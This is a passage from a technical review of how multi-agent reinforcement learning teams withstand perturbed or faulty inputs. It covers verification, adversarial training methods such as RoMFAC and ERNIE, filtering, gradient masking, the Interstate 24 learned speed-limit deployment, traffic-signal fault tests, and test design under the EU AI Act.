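The analysis starts from a model that lists the possible states, the actions and the probability of each outcome. The trained agents choose one joint action in each state, so only chance determines what happens next. The software begins in the starting state, runs the networks to get their actions, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. It then calculates the probabilities.

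A trained team visits few of the possible states, so software can analyze it without building the full model. In a job shop where four agents control machines that process two jobs, the full model has about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions. A standard tool ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. With the trained team, the software built only 11,629 states to find the probability that the team finishes both jobs, which took 2 hours and 20 minutes on a laptop.

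The other tasks were a railway with three trains and the dining philosophers, a classic problem in which neighbours at a round table share forks. The researchers checked each team with and without an FGSM attack of ε = 0.1 on all the agents. They also added denoisers, networks trained to restore the original observations. These are the probabilities of failure:

| Event | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
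|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: some jobs unfinished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Job shop: two machines work on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Job shop: the budget runs out | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Railway: some trains do not arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Railway: trains collide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Philosophers: two grab one fork, or one starves | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An average return would hide much of this. The attack barely affected the chance of finishing the jobs, but it made bankruptcy 25 times as likely. The denoisers removed the effect of the attack in the job shop and railway tasks. In the philosophers task, the denoiser made failure certain even without an attack. The trained team visited only seven states there, and the denoiser's training data included all of them.

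The states in these models consist of whole numbers, so rounding would again be a simpler defence, unless the researchers rescaled the inputs.

The probabilities are exact for the model, but they cover only the FGSM attack. A different perturbation of the same size might cause a collision on the railway. Han and colleagues' theory suggests a way to cover other perturbations too. Once the team's policy is fixed, the adversaries face an ordinary decision problem, and a model checker can calculate the worst case. With three permitted observations for each of four agents, it would have to consider 3⁴ = 81 combinations in every state, which is feasible for small models.

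Team size is again the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues could check up to 18 philosophers, but with 19 the model became too large to load. Each philosopher either eats or thinks, so the number of joint actions doubles with each added philosopher and reaches 262,144 with 18. The method also requires agents that act only on their current observation, which excludes the recurrent networks common in StarCraft teams.

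### How the proofs compare with the failures

The largest budget that Mu and colleagues certified was an L2 change of 0.038. Most attacks instead have an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each input, so comparing the two requires a conversion. If all 96 inputs of a StarCraft unit on 2s3z change by 0.05, the L2 size is 0.05 × √96 = 0.49, or 13 times the certified budget. An FGSM step of 0.05 per input cut a QMIX team's wins on this map from 97% to 9%. With 96 inputs, an L2 budget of 0.038 would guarantee protection only against changes of up to 0.004 to every input.

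The comparison is rough because the certificates and the attacks involve different teams of agents and different tasks. Nobody has shown that the grid teams fail under input changes of 0.05 or that a StarCraft team is safe under changes of 0.004.

Stronger smoothing would not easily close the gap. To certify a change of 0.05 to all 96 inputs, σ would have to be at least 0.15, and the network would have to choose the same action on nearly every noisy copy. In StarCraft, noise of that size moves each coordinate of an enemy's position by about 1.3 game units, compared with a shooting range of 6.

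The certificates also don't cover most missing or late inputs. A reading that drops from 0.5 to zero, for example, changes by 13 times the largest certified change.

The model of the environment can be wrong too. If a real machine breaks down more often than the 10% that Gross and colleagues assumed for the job shop, the calculated probabilities no longer apply. Retraining changes the network, so engineers would have to certify the agents again after every update.

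## Experiments on training agents to tolerate perturbation

Existing certificates cover only very small changes, so engineers who need more protection usually train the agents to tolerate errors and then test them. The test results are also evidence about why teams are sensitive. If different training removes the sensitivity while the task and inputs stay the same, the sensitivity comes from ordinary training rather than being a fixed property of such teams.

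### Training on perturbed observations

The most direct method, adversarial training, runs an attack during training:

1. Collect observations, actions and rewards while the team acts.
2. For some of the observations, compute a perturbation within the budget, usually with FGSM or PGD.
3. Update the policy so that it also acts well on the altered observations.
4. Repeat with new perturbations.

Ordinary training has no equivalent of step 3, so nothing discourages a policy that reacts badly to small errors.

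Researchers carry out these steps differently. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes 2017 work by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added perturbed states to a single agent's stored experience. They chose perturbations that made the agent's value estimates as inconsistent as possible with the rewards that followed.

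An attack that starts too early in training can stop the agents from learning the task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) therefore trains a normal policy before introducing adversarial observations. The paper studies small drones that must keep apart when their GPS positions are wrong. In Ahmed's experiments with robots on a shared grid, computing the perturbations on the policy's changing weights soon made the policy almost deterministic, and it stopped exploring. Ahmed solved this by computing them on a frozen copy of the original network instead.

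### RoMFAC with dozens of agents

*RoMFAC* (2022) applied adversarial training to large teams. It builds on mean-field actor-critic (MFAC), which simplifies learning by giving each agent the average action of its neighbours instead of every neighbour's action. RoMFAC adds an action loss for each agent:

L_act = max over δ of −log π(z | s + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here z is the action to which the policy π assigns the highest probability in the true state s, and PGD searches for the worst δ. The actor then minimises −J + μL_act, where J is the expected return and μ sets the weight of the action loss. The researchers first trained with μ = 0 until the policy was stable. They then raised μ gradually to its maximum three times, starting from zero each time.

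They tested the agents in a battle between two sides of 64 and in a pursuit with 32 predators. The attack was a 10-step PGD with ε = 0.075, and each result comes from 50 episodes. The table includes a simpler defence that kept μ fixed and raised ε gradually during training:

| Agents attacked | Battles won: MFAC | Fixed μ | RoMFAC | Pursuit return: MFAC | Fixed μ | RoMFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
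| 0 | 66% | 52% | 100% | 3,674 | 3,036 | 3,845 |
| 16 | 24% | 36% | 86% | 2,356 | 2,931 | 3,725 |
| 32 | 0% | 34% | 88% | 1,089 | 3,015 | 3,714 |
| 64 | 0% | 24% | 90% | – | – | – |

The paper also lists pursuit results for 48 and 64 attacked agents, although there were only 32 predators. These results are close to those for 32, as they would be if all the predators were attacked in each case.

With all 32 predators under attack, MFAC kept 30% of its normal return and RoMFAC kept 97%. The simpler defence kept 99%, but its normal return was 17% lower than MFAC's. Both defences removed nearly all the sensitivity to this attack in the pursuit, and differed mainly in their return when the observations were accurate.

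The researchers report that RoMFAC improves performance even without an attack. In the battle, the rise from 66% to 100% is too large to be chance variation between episodes. In the pursuit, the gain of 171 points has a standard error of about 96, so it could be due to chance. The researchers seem to have trained only one team with each method, and repeated training runs can differ considerably. All the attacks in the test were of the kind used in training, so these results do not show how well RoMFAC works against other perturbations.

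### Why smoothness should help

A second approach penalises policies that change quickly with their inputs. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, introduced ERNIE, which takes this approach, and proved a link between smoothness and robustness. They call a policy L-smooth if changing the observation by an amount d shifts its action probabilities by at most Ld in total. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then perturbations of size up to ε can change the expected discounted return by at most

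2Lε / (1 − γ)².

The proof combines two effects. At each step, the perturbation shifts the action probabilities by at most Lε. These shifts also change which states the agents reach, and after t steps the state probabilities have moved by at most tLε. Weighting both effects by γᵗ and summing over all time steps gives the bound.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. With γ = 0.99, it equals 20,000Lε, while the highest possible return is 100. For it to guarantee a loss of at most 2 points at ε = 0.05, L could be no more than 0.002, so a perturbation could shift the action probabilities by at most 0.0001. This is harder to achieve with larger teams, because the proof treats the team as one agent, and if each of n agents' probabilities can shift by Lε, the joint probabilities can shift by up to nLε.

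Bukharin and colleagues also proved that a smooth policy can be close to optimal if the rewards and the environment's behaviour change smoothly with the state. But many team tasks have sharp thresholds. For instance, a StarCraft unit can hit an enemy only within its shooting range. The researchers argue in response that most environments are smooth in most states, and that a policy with sharp changes would be fragile anyway.

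### How ERNIE trains a smooth policy

For each agent i, ERNIE measures the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the policy's output:

R(oᵢ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( πᵢ(oᵢ + δ), πᵢ(oᵢ) ).

D measures the difference between two outputs. For action probabilities it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for MADDPG's actions or a network's action values it is an ordinary distance. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the sum of the agents' average R values. A policy that ignores its observations has R = 0, so too large a λ would produce agents that are robust but useless.

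Bukharin and colleagues found that this training could be unstable, because a small change in the perturbation may produce a large change in the policy. They therefore treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating the follower's response. The policy is the leader and the perturbation is the follower, so each update to the policy's weights accounts for how the perturbation would change with those weights.

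A policy with one parameter, θ, shows the difference. Let its output be θo, and let D be the squared change in output when the input changes by δ, so D = θ²δ². The search starts at δ₀ = 0.1 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which gives δ₁ = 0.1(1 + θ²). At θ = 1, δ₁ is 0.2. If the update treats δ₁ as fixed, the gradient of the penalty with respect to θ is 2θδ₁² = 0.08. But a larger θ also makes δ₁ larger, which adds another 0.08, so the full gradient is 0.16, twice as large.

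A version called ERNIE-A trains agents to tolerate harmful actions by teammates. It penalises the change in the team's estimated value when up to K agents switch actions, and it searches for the most influential switches one agent at a time. The researchers found K = 1 sufficient in their experiments.

### What ERNIE achieved

The main experiments used traffic signals at four junctions. Bukharin and colleagues trained the agents without perturbations in the environment and then changed the test conditions. The table shows average rewards with COMA, an algorithm that gives each agent its own actor and trains them with a shared critic. Values closer to zero are better:

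| Test condition | COMA | ERNIE, perturbation treated as fixed | ERNIE, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −94.0 | −83.1 | −78.4 |
| Observation noise of 0.1 | −108.1 | −84.7 | −86.4 |
| Observation noise of 1.0 | −113.2 | −101.4 | −102.5 |
| Cars at 30 m/s | −108.5 | −91.7 | −91.7 |

ERNIE scored higher than COMA in every condition, but much of that advantage existed without perturbation. Noise of 0.1 lowered COMA's score by 14 points and that of the full version of ERNIE by 8, which suggests that ERNIE was less sensitive. But noise of 1.0 lowered COMA's score by 19 points and the full version's by 24. The full gradient helped under the training conditions but made almost no difference under perturbation.

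ERNIE's effect on larger road networks depended on the training algorithm. The researchers copied the four trained agents to fill a grid of 16 junctions. With QCOMBO, which learns individual and team values together, ERNIE improved the reward from −402 to −217. With COMA, the full version of ERNIE scored −394, compared with −384 for the ordinary agents. On 36 junctions, ERNIE again improved the reward with QCOMBO and slightly reduced it with COMA.

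In the particle environments, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level tested. In the traffic task, ERNIE-A earned more reward than the ordinary agents when a randomly selected agent took a harmful action 3% or 5% of the time. A simpler defence, training with Gaussian perturbations, worked well against Gaussian noise but poorly when car speeds were changed.

In a three-agent navigation task, training with ERNIE took 62% longer than training with ordinary MADDPG. The observation tests used random noise rather than an optimised attack, so they do not show whether ERNIE achieved the worst-case smoothness its penalty is meant to produce.

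### Filtering and cross-checking

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and process its inputs. A typical filter works as follows:

1. Predict the input from past observations, other sensors or teammates' messages.
2. Compare the prediction with the input that arrives.
3. Accept, correct or discard the input according to the difference.

Gross and colleagues' denoisers and the reconstruction network for late observations both correct the input. However, a correction can also make a team that was working well fail, as happened in the dining philosophers task. Mitchell and colleagues (2020) dealt with unreliable messages by estimating the probability that each partner was truthful. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes that method and argues that such defences add processing for abnormal messages without really changing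 how the agents communicate.

Filters of this kind are better at catching large changes than small ones. Suppose an honest message about an object's position differs from the receiver's own estimate by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A false message may differ by anything from −1 to 1, and 5% of messages are false. If a message differs by 0.5, the probability that it is false is over 99.9%. If it differs by 0.05, the probability is only 0.7%, lower than the 5% before the check. An attacker who knows the filter can keep false messages within the error it accepts, although this also limits the harm each message can do.

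### Whether protection extends to other perturbations

Lee and colleagues compared several defences on QMIX teams in six StarCraft maps. All the teams trained for 10 million time steps, so differences in normal performance do not come from extra practice. The FGSM attack altered one randomly selected agent's observation at each step, with ε = 0.1. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the six maps:

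| Trained with | No attack | FGSM | Noise and random actions | Wolfpack attack on actions | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97 | 74 | 72 | 40 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise | 97 | 87 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 85 | 81 | 55 | 7 |
| Learned observation attacker | 97 | 91 | 81 | 63 | 11 |
| FGSM | 97 | 97 | 84 | 61 | 9 |
| Wolfpack attack | 98 | 89 | 85 | 92 | 14 |
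| Interaction-breaking attack | 99 | 93 | 89 | 86 | 86 |

FGSM training recovered almost all the games that ordinary teams lost to FGSM, without reducing the normal win rate. Training with Gaussian noise recovered more than half of them, slightly more than ERNIE did. Adding noise during training can therefore help an engineer who cannot use a more complex defence a good deal, at least against a one-step attack.

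Training against one kind of perturbation gave partial protection against others. Training against altered observations raised the win rate under the Wolfpack attack from 40% to 61%, even though that attack changes actions. Training against the Wolfpack attack also helped against FGSM. These results fit the broad comparison, which found that robustness to different kinds of perturbation is less closely related but did not find that it is unrelated.

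The interaction-breaking attack, which zeroes inputs and also changes actions, defeated every team that had not trained against it. Lee and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence against it, and tuned the defence's settings for each map. They report that estimating which inputs to hide adds only slightly to training time.

Their tests on SMACv2 help show whether the sensitivity results hold beyond the original maps, where agents can win by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. Across three SMACv2 scenarios, FGSM reduced the ordinary teams' average win rate from 54% to 33%. Teams trained with FGSM won 53% without the attack and 56% under it, so their low sensitivity did not depend on a map where agents could win without using their observations.

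### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

A defence can defeat an attack by hiding the gradient that the attack uses, without making the agent less sensitive. In the earlier example of an agent with 96 inputs, the best action leads by 0.1 and changes under an optimised perturbation of 0.05. If that agent had only two actions, multiplying both action values by 10,000 would not change the action it takes on any observation, so it would be exactly as sensitive as before.

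The first action's scaled value now exceeds the second's by 1,000. FGSM's usual loss converts the values into probabilities, which gives the second action a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. FGSM then leaves the observation unchanged, and the agent appears perfectly robust. An attacker who directly minimises the difference between the two values would find the same harmful perturbation as before.

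In an adaptive test, the tester looks for weaknesses in the attack and changes it to suit the defence. The tester can use a different loss, more steps, several random starting points, perturbations computed on another network, or a search that needs no gradients. If the agents have a filter, the attack should optimise through the filter and the policy together. If a one-step attack or random noise does more harm than a long search with the same budget, the search may be faulty.

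Lee and colleagues' FGSM test was not adaptive in this sense, because it lowered the value of the chosen action with the same kind of single step used in training. The high win rate of the FGSM-trained teams may therefore overstate how well they would withstand PGD or an attack that raises the value of a particular harmful action.

Ahmed came closer to an adaptive test with four robots on an 8×8 grid. The attacks used the defended network's own gradients, and one test repeated a 10-step PGD from five random starting points and kept the worst result. The first defence combined perturbed observations with two smoothness penalties, and Ahmed selected the version that did best under attack. The second continued the training for 50,000 steps with a term that rewards stable actions under Gaussian noise. The figures are the percentages of robots that reached their goals:

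| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.20 | PGD, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| First defence | 96.7 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Second defence | 95.0 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

At ε = 0.30, twice the budget used in training, the second defence recovered 62% of the success lost to the attack. Without an attack, it lowered success by less than one percentage point. The gains at ε = 0.20 are less certain because each result comes from only 30 episodes per start.

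Ahmed also reports that a single FGSM step with ε = 0.20 reduced the ordinary team's success to 2.5%, far below the 72.5% under PGD with the same ε. Either the 2.5% comes from a different test or the PGD search missed much more harmful perturbations. Until someone resolves this, the PGD figures are weak evidence of how the defended robots would perform in the worst case.

Making a policy smoother was not enough to produce a good team. Ahmed also trained a network to copy a robust policy's behaviour while making its actions more stable under noise. This network had the largest average certified budget of any network, but only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals even when there was no attack. The copied policy led the robots into situations that its training data did not cover.

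Every input in this task is either 0 or 1, so rounding the inputs would again be a simpler defence, and it would fully protect against these PGD attacks. Rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but the protection doesn't depend on that, because the network receives the same input as it would without the attack. Rounding would not help when a faulty sensor turns a 0 into a 1.

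## Applied systems and testing before deployment

Most of the agent teams described so far carried out whatever actions their networks chose. In a field system, other software filters the inputs, limits the actions and can override the agents, so the system's sensitivity depends on that software as well as on the network. Field evidence is scarce. The warehouse, quadrotor and power-grid comparisons above ran in simulators, and *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learned signal control remains largely untested under the complex, coordinated conditions of real streets. The clearest example of learned agents in regular operation is on a highway in Tennessee.

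### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 agents that set speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Each agent controls the signs on one overhead gantry and chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph every 30 seconds. It observes five numbers: the traffic speed and density at its own sensor, the same two readings for the next agent upstream, and the limit chosen by the next agent downstream.

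The researchers trained eight agents in a simulator with MAPPO. The agents shared one network, which now runs at all 67 gantries. It has controlled real traffic since 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

Zhang and colleagues compared two sources of input, but they report no test with added noise or worst-case perturbations. The agents normally use roadside radar data averaged over 90 seconds. On part of the highway, cameras measure speeds in much finer detail. For 15 weekday mornings, the researchers calculated what the agents would have done with the camera data instead.

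Among drivers who met traffic slower than 30 mph, 88.6% had just passed a sign showing 30 when the learned agents used radar, compared with 94.0% when they used cameras. The better inputs cut missed warnings by nearly half and reduced false warnings from 1.6% to 0.8%. Coarse or late readings can therefore affect a deployed team even when no sensor is faulty. Even with radar, the learned agents did better than the older rule-based system, which gave correct warnings only 74.4% of the time with the same radar.

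The radar-fed agents appeared to succeed 98.0% of the time when the researchers scored them with radar data, but the cameras showed a success rate of 88.6%. A perturbation test should therefore score a team on the true state of the environment, or at least on sensors that the agents do not use.

None of the field reports described here links a failure to a small change in the inputs. This is weak evidence that no such failure has happened, because if one had, the logs would contain only a plausible reading and a permitted speed limit.

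### What the safeguards can catch

The highway system has several safeguards that benchmark teams lack:

- **Averaging:** The 90-second average smooths out brief errors.
- **Step limit:** A gantry cannot show a limit more than 10 mph above that of the next gantry downstream.
- **Speed matching:** If an agent chooses 30 mph, or 70 mph in dense traffic, the software substitutes the measured speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10. The step limit still applies to a choice of 30.
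- **Bounce rule:** If one gantry shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, the software lowers it to the higher of theirs.
- **Human operators:** Staff at a traffic centre monitor the road and can cap the limits.

The engineers designed most of these rules to meet road regulations and operating requirements, but the rules also change how a wrong input affects the posted speed limit. Suppose traffic is moving at 52 mph and a tiny input error makes an agent choose 30 instead of 60. If the next gantry downstream shows at least 50, speed matching replaces the 30 with 60 and the error does no harm. If the error makes the agent choose 40, speed matching does not apply and the signs show 40.

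The same safeguard, speed matching, fails when the reading itself has a large error. If the sensor wrongly reports 24 mph and the agent chooses 30, speed matching confirms the 30. The step limit then holds the next three gantries upstream to at most 40, 50 and 60 mph. Because gantries are about half a mile apart, one false reading lowers the limits along roughly two miles of road.

Averaging also reduces independent errors but leaves a constant offset unchanged. If three 30-second readings have equal weight and independent errors, the typical error of their average is 42% smaller than that of a single reading.

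The agents' choices reached the signs unaltered about 98% of the time at gantries with the usual maximum of 70 mph, but only 86.5% of the time in the eastbound rush hour. A daily average therefore understates how much the system relies on its safeguards in heavy traffic, when a perturbation test matters most.

### Cars that smooth traffic

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium ran 100 automated cars on the same highway to reduce stop-and-go waves. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that Nissan, GM and Toyota took part and the organisers trained more than 150 drivers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the learned controllers in the trial as single-agent algorithms. The trial therefore shows that a learned policy can run in many cars at once, but it does not show how agents trained together handle wrong inputs.

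*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller developed for this highway. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It also receives traffic speeds from further ahead, which arrive about three minutes late. The cars do not send each other messages. In simulation, the controller still worked when the researchers removed the information from further ahead.

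A fail-safe brakes the car whenever the gap falls below

6 × (1.133v + 1 − v_lead),

where v is the car's speed and v_lead is the speed of the car in front, both in metres per second. The formula exaggerates the car's own speed to leave a margin for safety. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 6 × 5 = 30 metres.

The fail-safe uses the same measurements as the learned policy, so it is also sensitive to errors in them. If the sensor overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the minimum gap shrinks to 18 metres. An error of 5 m/s reduces it to zero. A test that perturbs the network's inputs but gives the fail-safe accurate ones would make the fail-safe look more reliable than it is.

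### Noise and missing sensors at traffic signals

*CoordLight* (2026) provides more detailed evidence on perturbed inputs, from simulated networks of traffic signals. Its agents trained with accurate inputs and then received noisy measurements of the leading vehicle's position. Their performance declined gradually with typical errors of 10, 20 and 30 metres. This is reassuring about random errors in that one measurement, but the test did not cover a persistent offset or a failed camera.

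Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, tested a wider range of faults on road networks with 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou. The table shows average travel times in seconds for Advanced-CoLight, a learned controller that coordinates neighbouring junctions, and Advanced-MaxPressure, a hand-written rule based on the traffic waiting on each side of a junction. Fixed timing uses no sensors, so the faults cannot affect it.

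| Traffic data | Fixed timing | CoLight, uniform noise | CoLight, action attack | CoLight, value attack | CoLight, half the sensors missing | MaxPressure, uniform noise | MaxPressure, half the sensors missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 483 | 455 | 493 | 699 | 313 | 1,060 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 749 | 564 | 344 | 683 | 302 | 1,210 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 482 | 447 | 376 | 628 | 293 | 1,110 |
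| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 971 | 752 | 507 | 625 | 356 | 1,187 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 568 | 497 | 442 | 499 | 363 | 783 |

The noise and both attacks could change each input by up to 3.5. If the inputs are vehicle counts, as is common in signal control, that is a large error for a lane with five waiting cars and a moderate one for a lane with 30. The action attack searched for the change that would most alter the controller's choices, while the value attack searched for one that would lower the controller's estimate of future reward. Both attacks could query the controller but did not use its weights.

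Uniform noise harmed CoLight more than the action attack did on all five traffic datasets, and more than the value attack did on four. Every random change was within the attacks' budget, so their searches failed to find more harmful perturbations that were available. The value attack evaluated each action using the false observation instead of the true one, a flaw that probably also weakened the observation attack of Guo, Liu and Zhou. A tester who ran only the action and value attacks would have underestimated how much small input changes could harm CoLight.

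With uniform noise, traffic was always slower under CoLight, a learned controller, than under fixed timing, and always faster under MaxPressure. Learning alone does not explain the difference, because Advanced-MPLight, which is also learned, had a travel time of 355 seconds on the Hangzhou 1 data, compared with 971 for CoLight.

When half the sensors failed, MaxPressure was the slower of the two controllers in the table, probably because it gave little green time to roads where the failed sensors showed no cars. In *Towards Secure Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Zhen and colleagues suggest filtering harmful inputs or switching to another trained policy during an attack. Li and colleagues' results show that engineers need to test any fallback under the fault that would trigger it. Switching from CoLight to MaxPressure would help with noise but make matters worse with missing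 sensors. Fixed timing would be better than either when sensors are missing.

Li and colleagues' defence reconstructs missing readings from the working sensors, earlier readings and the previous signal setting. Across their missing-sensor tests, it reduced travel times by an average of 12.75% compared with an earlier defence. With half the sensors missing, MaxPressure with this defence beat fixed timing on three of the five datasets, but on Jinan 2 trips took 912 seconds, compared with 369 under fixed timing. The defence needs a separate detector to identify wrong inputs. The researchers left the detector out of these tests, so the results do not include the effect of missed faults or false alarms.

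The researchers also tested the system outside the simulator, connecting four radars, a computer and a commercial signal controller at a real junction for just over nine hours. The system produced a decision in 99.79% of its cycles and never recommended a signal setting outside the permitted plan. Separately, they deleted half the channels from an hour of recorded sensor data and reconstructed much of what was missing. These trials show that the equipment can run fast enough and that the method works on real measurements, but not how perturbed inputs would affect traffic across a network of real junctions.

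*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes sensor failures as common in real deployments but leaves testing their effects to future research.

### Choosing the faults and their size

A useful test begins with a list of what could go wrong. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) defines robustness to include sensor failures, changes in demand, road incidents and adversarial conditions. For sensitivity to inputs, the list should include at least random noise, constant offsets, and late, frozen and missing readings.

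If deliberate attacks are a concern, the tester should also state what each attacker can alter, what it knows and what it wants. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) points out that most earlier attacks on learned signal controllers assume a great deal of knowledge or control, such as access to the network's gradients or many coordinated vehicles. In its view, a more realistic attacker is a single sender of false reports who can observe only one approach to a junction. The attacker's aim matters because a team of agents may resist attacks with one aim and fail under those with another. Standen and colleagues distinguish attacks that force a particular action from those that steer an agent towards a chosen state or reduce its reward.

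For ordinary faults, engineers can set the perturbation budget from measured sensor errors. They could compare a detector's queue counts with counts from video for several weeks, covering rain, darkness and rush hours. Suppose the detector is within three vehicles of the correct number 99% of the time, and the software rescales counts from 0–40 to the range from −1 to 1. The budget for that input is then

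ε = 3 × 2 / 40 = 0.15.

Each type of input needs its own error budget, which for a flag is a measured probability that the flag is wrong. Engineers should also separate the average error, a constant offset, from the variation around it, because filters remove the two to different extents.

An attacker can introduce errors that a sensor would not normally make, though checks on the readings may limit them. If the software rejects any count that differs from a second sensor's by more than six vehicles, an attacker who controls one sensor can shift its count by up to six, or ε = 0.30. Without such a check, the test should allow the whole range of the input.

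The tester should perturb the raw sensor reading, before any filtering or calculation. That keeps related inputs consistent and passes the error to every agent that uses the sensor. On Interstate 24, for example, one sensor usually supplies both its own agent and the next agent downstream, so perturbing only one agent's observation would miss part of the effect of a faulty radar.

### Running the test

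With the faults and budgets fixed, the test can proceed as follows:

1. Run the team with accurate inputs to establish its normal results.
2. Perturb each agent alone, then groups that share a sensor or a network connection, then all the agents.
3. For each group, try random noise, constant offsets and an optimised perturbation of the same maximum size. Test late and missing readings separately.
4. Repeat the tests with the complete system, including its filters, action limits and fallback controllers.
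5. Stop the perturbation and measure how long the system takes to recover.

Tests should use the same ε whether they perturb one agent's inputs or every agent's. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does not do this. A four-agent team has only 15 possible groups of agents to perturb, so engineers can test them all. With 67 agents there are 2,211 pairs alone, so engineers would have to choose groups that share equipment or search for the most harmful combinations.

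If noise does more harm than an optimised perturbation of the same size, the tester should keep the noise result as the worst case found so far and improve the search for harmful perturbations.

Running the tests with and without the safeguards shows whether the protection comes from the network or from the safeguards. If the network is sensitive but the complete system is not, the operator depends on the safeguards and should find out what happens when they fail. For instance, a redundant sensor gives little protection if it loses power along with the main one.

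Tests should also include human operators with realistic response times. On Interstate 24, incident reports entered the traffic centre's database more than nine minutes after congestion began, on average. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 18 decisions in nine minutes. Operators may take more or less time to notice a faulty sensor than a traffic jam, so engineers should measure that delay in a drill.

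Team return is only one measure of harm, so the tester should also count safety violations and, for tasks that end on completion, record episode length. To compare recovery fairly, the tester should run every version of the system from the same disturbed state, in addition to the runs that start from the states the perturbations produced.

Before a new version of the system's software goes live on Interstate 24, the engineers run it on real traffic data for about a month without letting it control the signs. Perturbing a copy of that data would show how often small errors change the agents' decisions on a real road. Testing how those decisions affect traffic would still require the simulator. The engineers had released 16 versions by December 2024, so the tests have to be practical to repeat.

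### An example with four junctions

This example uses a hypothetical network of four signal-controlled junctions, A to D, and invented numbers. Junction C is at the end of a motorway exit with room for 25 cars. A longer queue would reach the motorway, where fast traffic could run into it. Before testing, the engineers decide that a perturbation may increase the average delay by at most 10%, and that the queue may reach the motorway in at most 1% of rush hours.

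They set ε = 0.15 from measured errors, as above, and simulate 200 rush hours for each test:

| Perturbation | Average delay per car, seconds | Rush hours with a queue on the motorway | Minutes to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | – |
| Random noise, all junctions | 41 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimised, A alone | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimised, B alone | 42 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimised, C alone | 43 | 58 | 19 |
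| Optimised, D alone | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimised, all junctions | 47 | 83 | 24 |

An engineer who tested only with random noise would see a 2.5% increase in delay and one dangerous queue in 200 rush hours, apparently within both limits. The system would also pass if the engineer tested each junction separately but measured only delay, because the largest increase is 7.5% and the average is 5%. But perturbing junction C alone puts a queue on the motorway in 29% of rush hours.

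The average delay barely reflects this because only 5% of the network's cars use the exit. If each of them waits an extra minute, the average for all cars rises by three seconds. Averaging over junctions also understates the danger at C, where the rate of dangerous queues is four times the 7% average across the four single-junction tests.

If an event never occurs in n independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. After 200 runs without the event, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Engineers would need about 300 such runs to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%.

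The engineers next give C accurate inputs but make it choose its signals at random. If dangerous queues appear in 150 of 200 rush hours, the network depends heavily on C, and retraining the agent to tolerate perturbed counts would not be enough. A better remedy might be a separate detector near the top of the exit that forces a green light when the queue gets long. The engineers would then repeat the tests with this safeguard working, and again with its detector broken.

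### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for the robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires protection against outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err.

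Article 15 does not set a perturbation budget or require a particular test, but Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The limits in the four-junction example are thresholds of this kind. Average return alone would be hard to defend as a suitable metric for a system that can cause a collision without lowering that average much.

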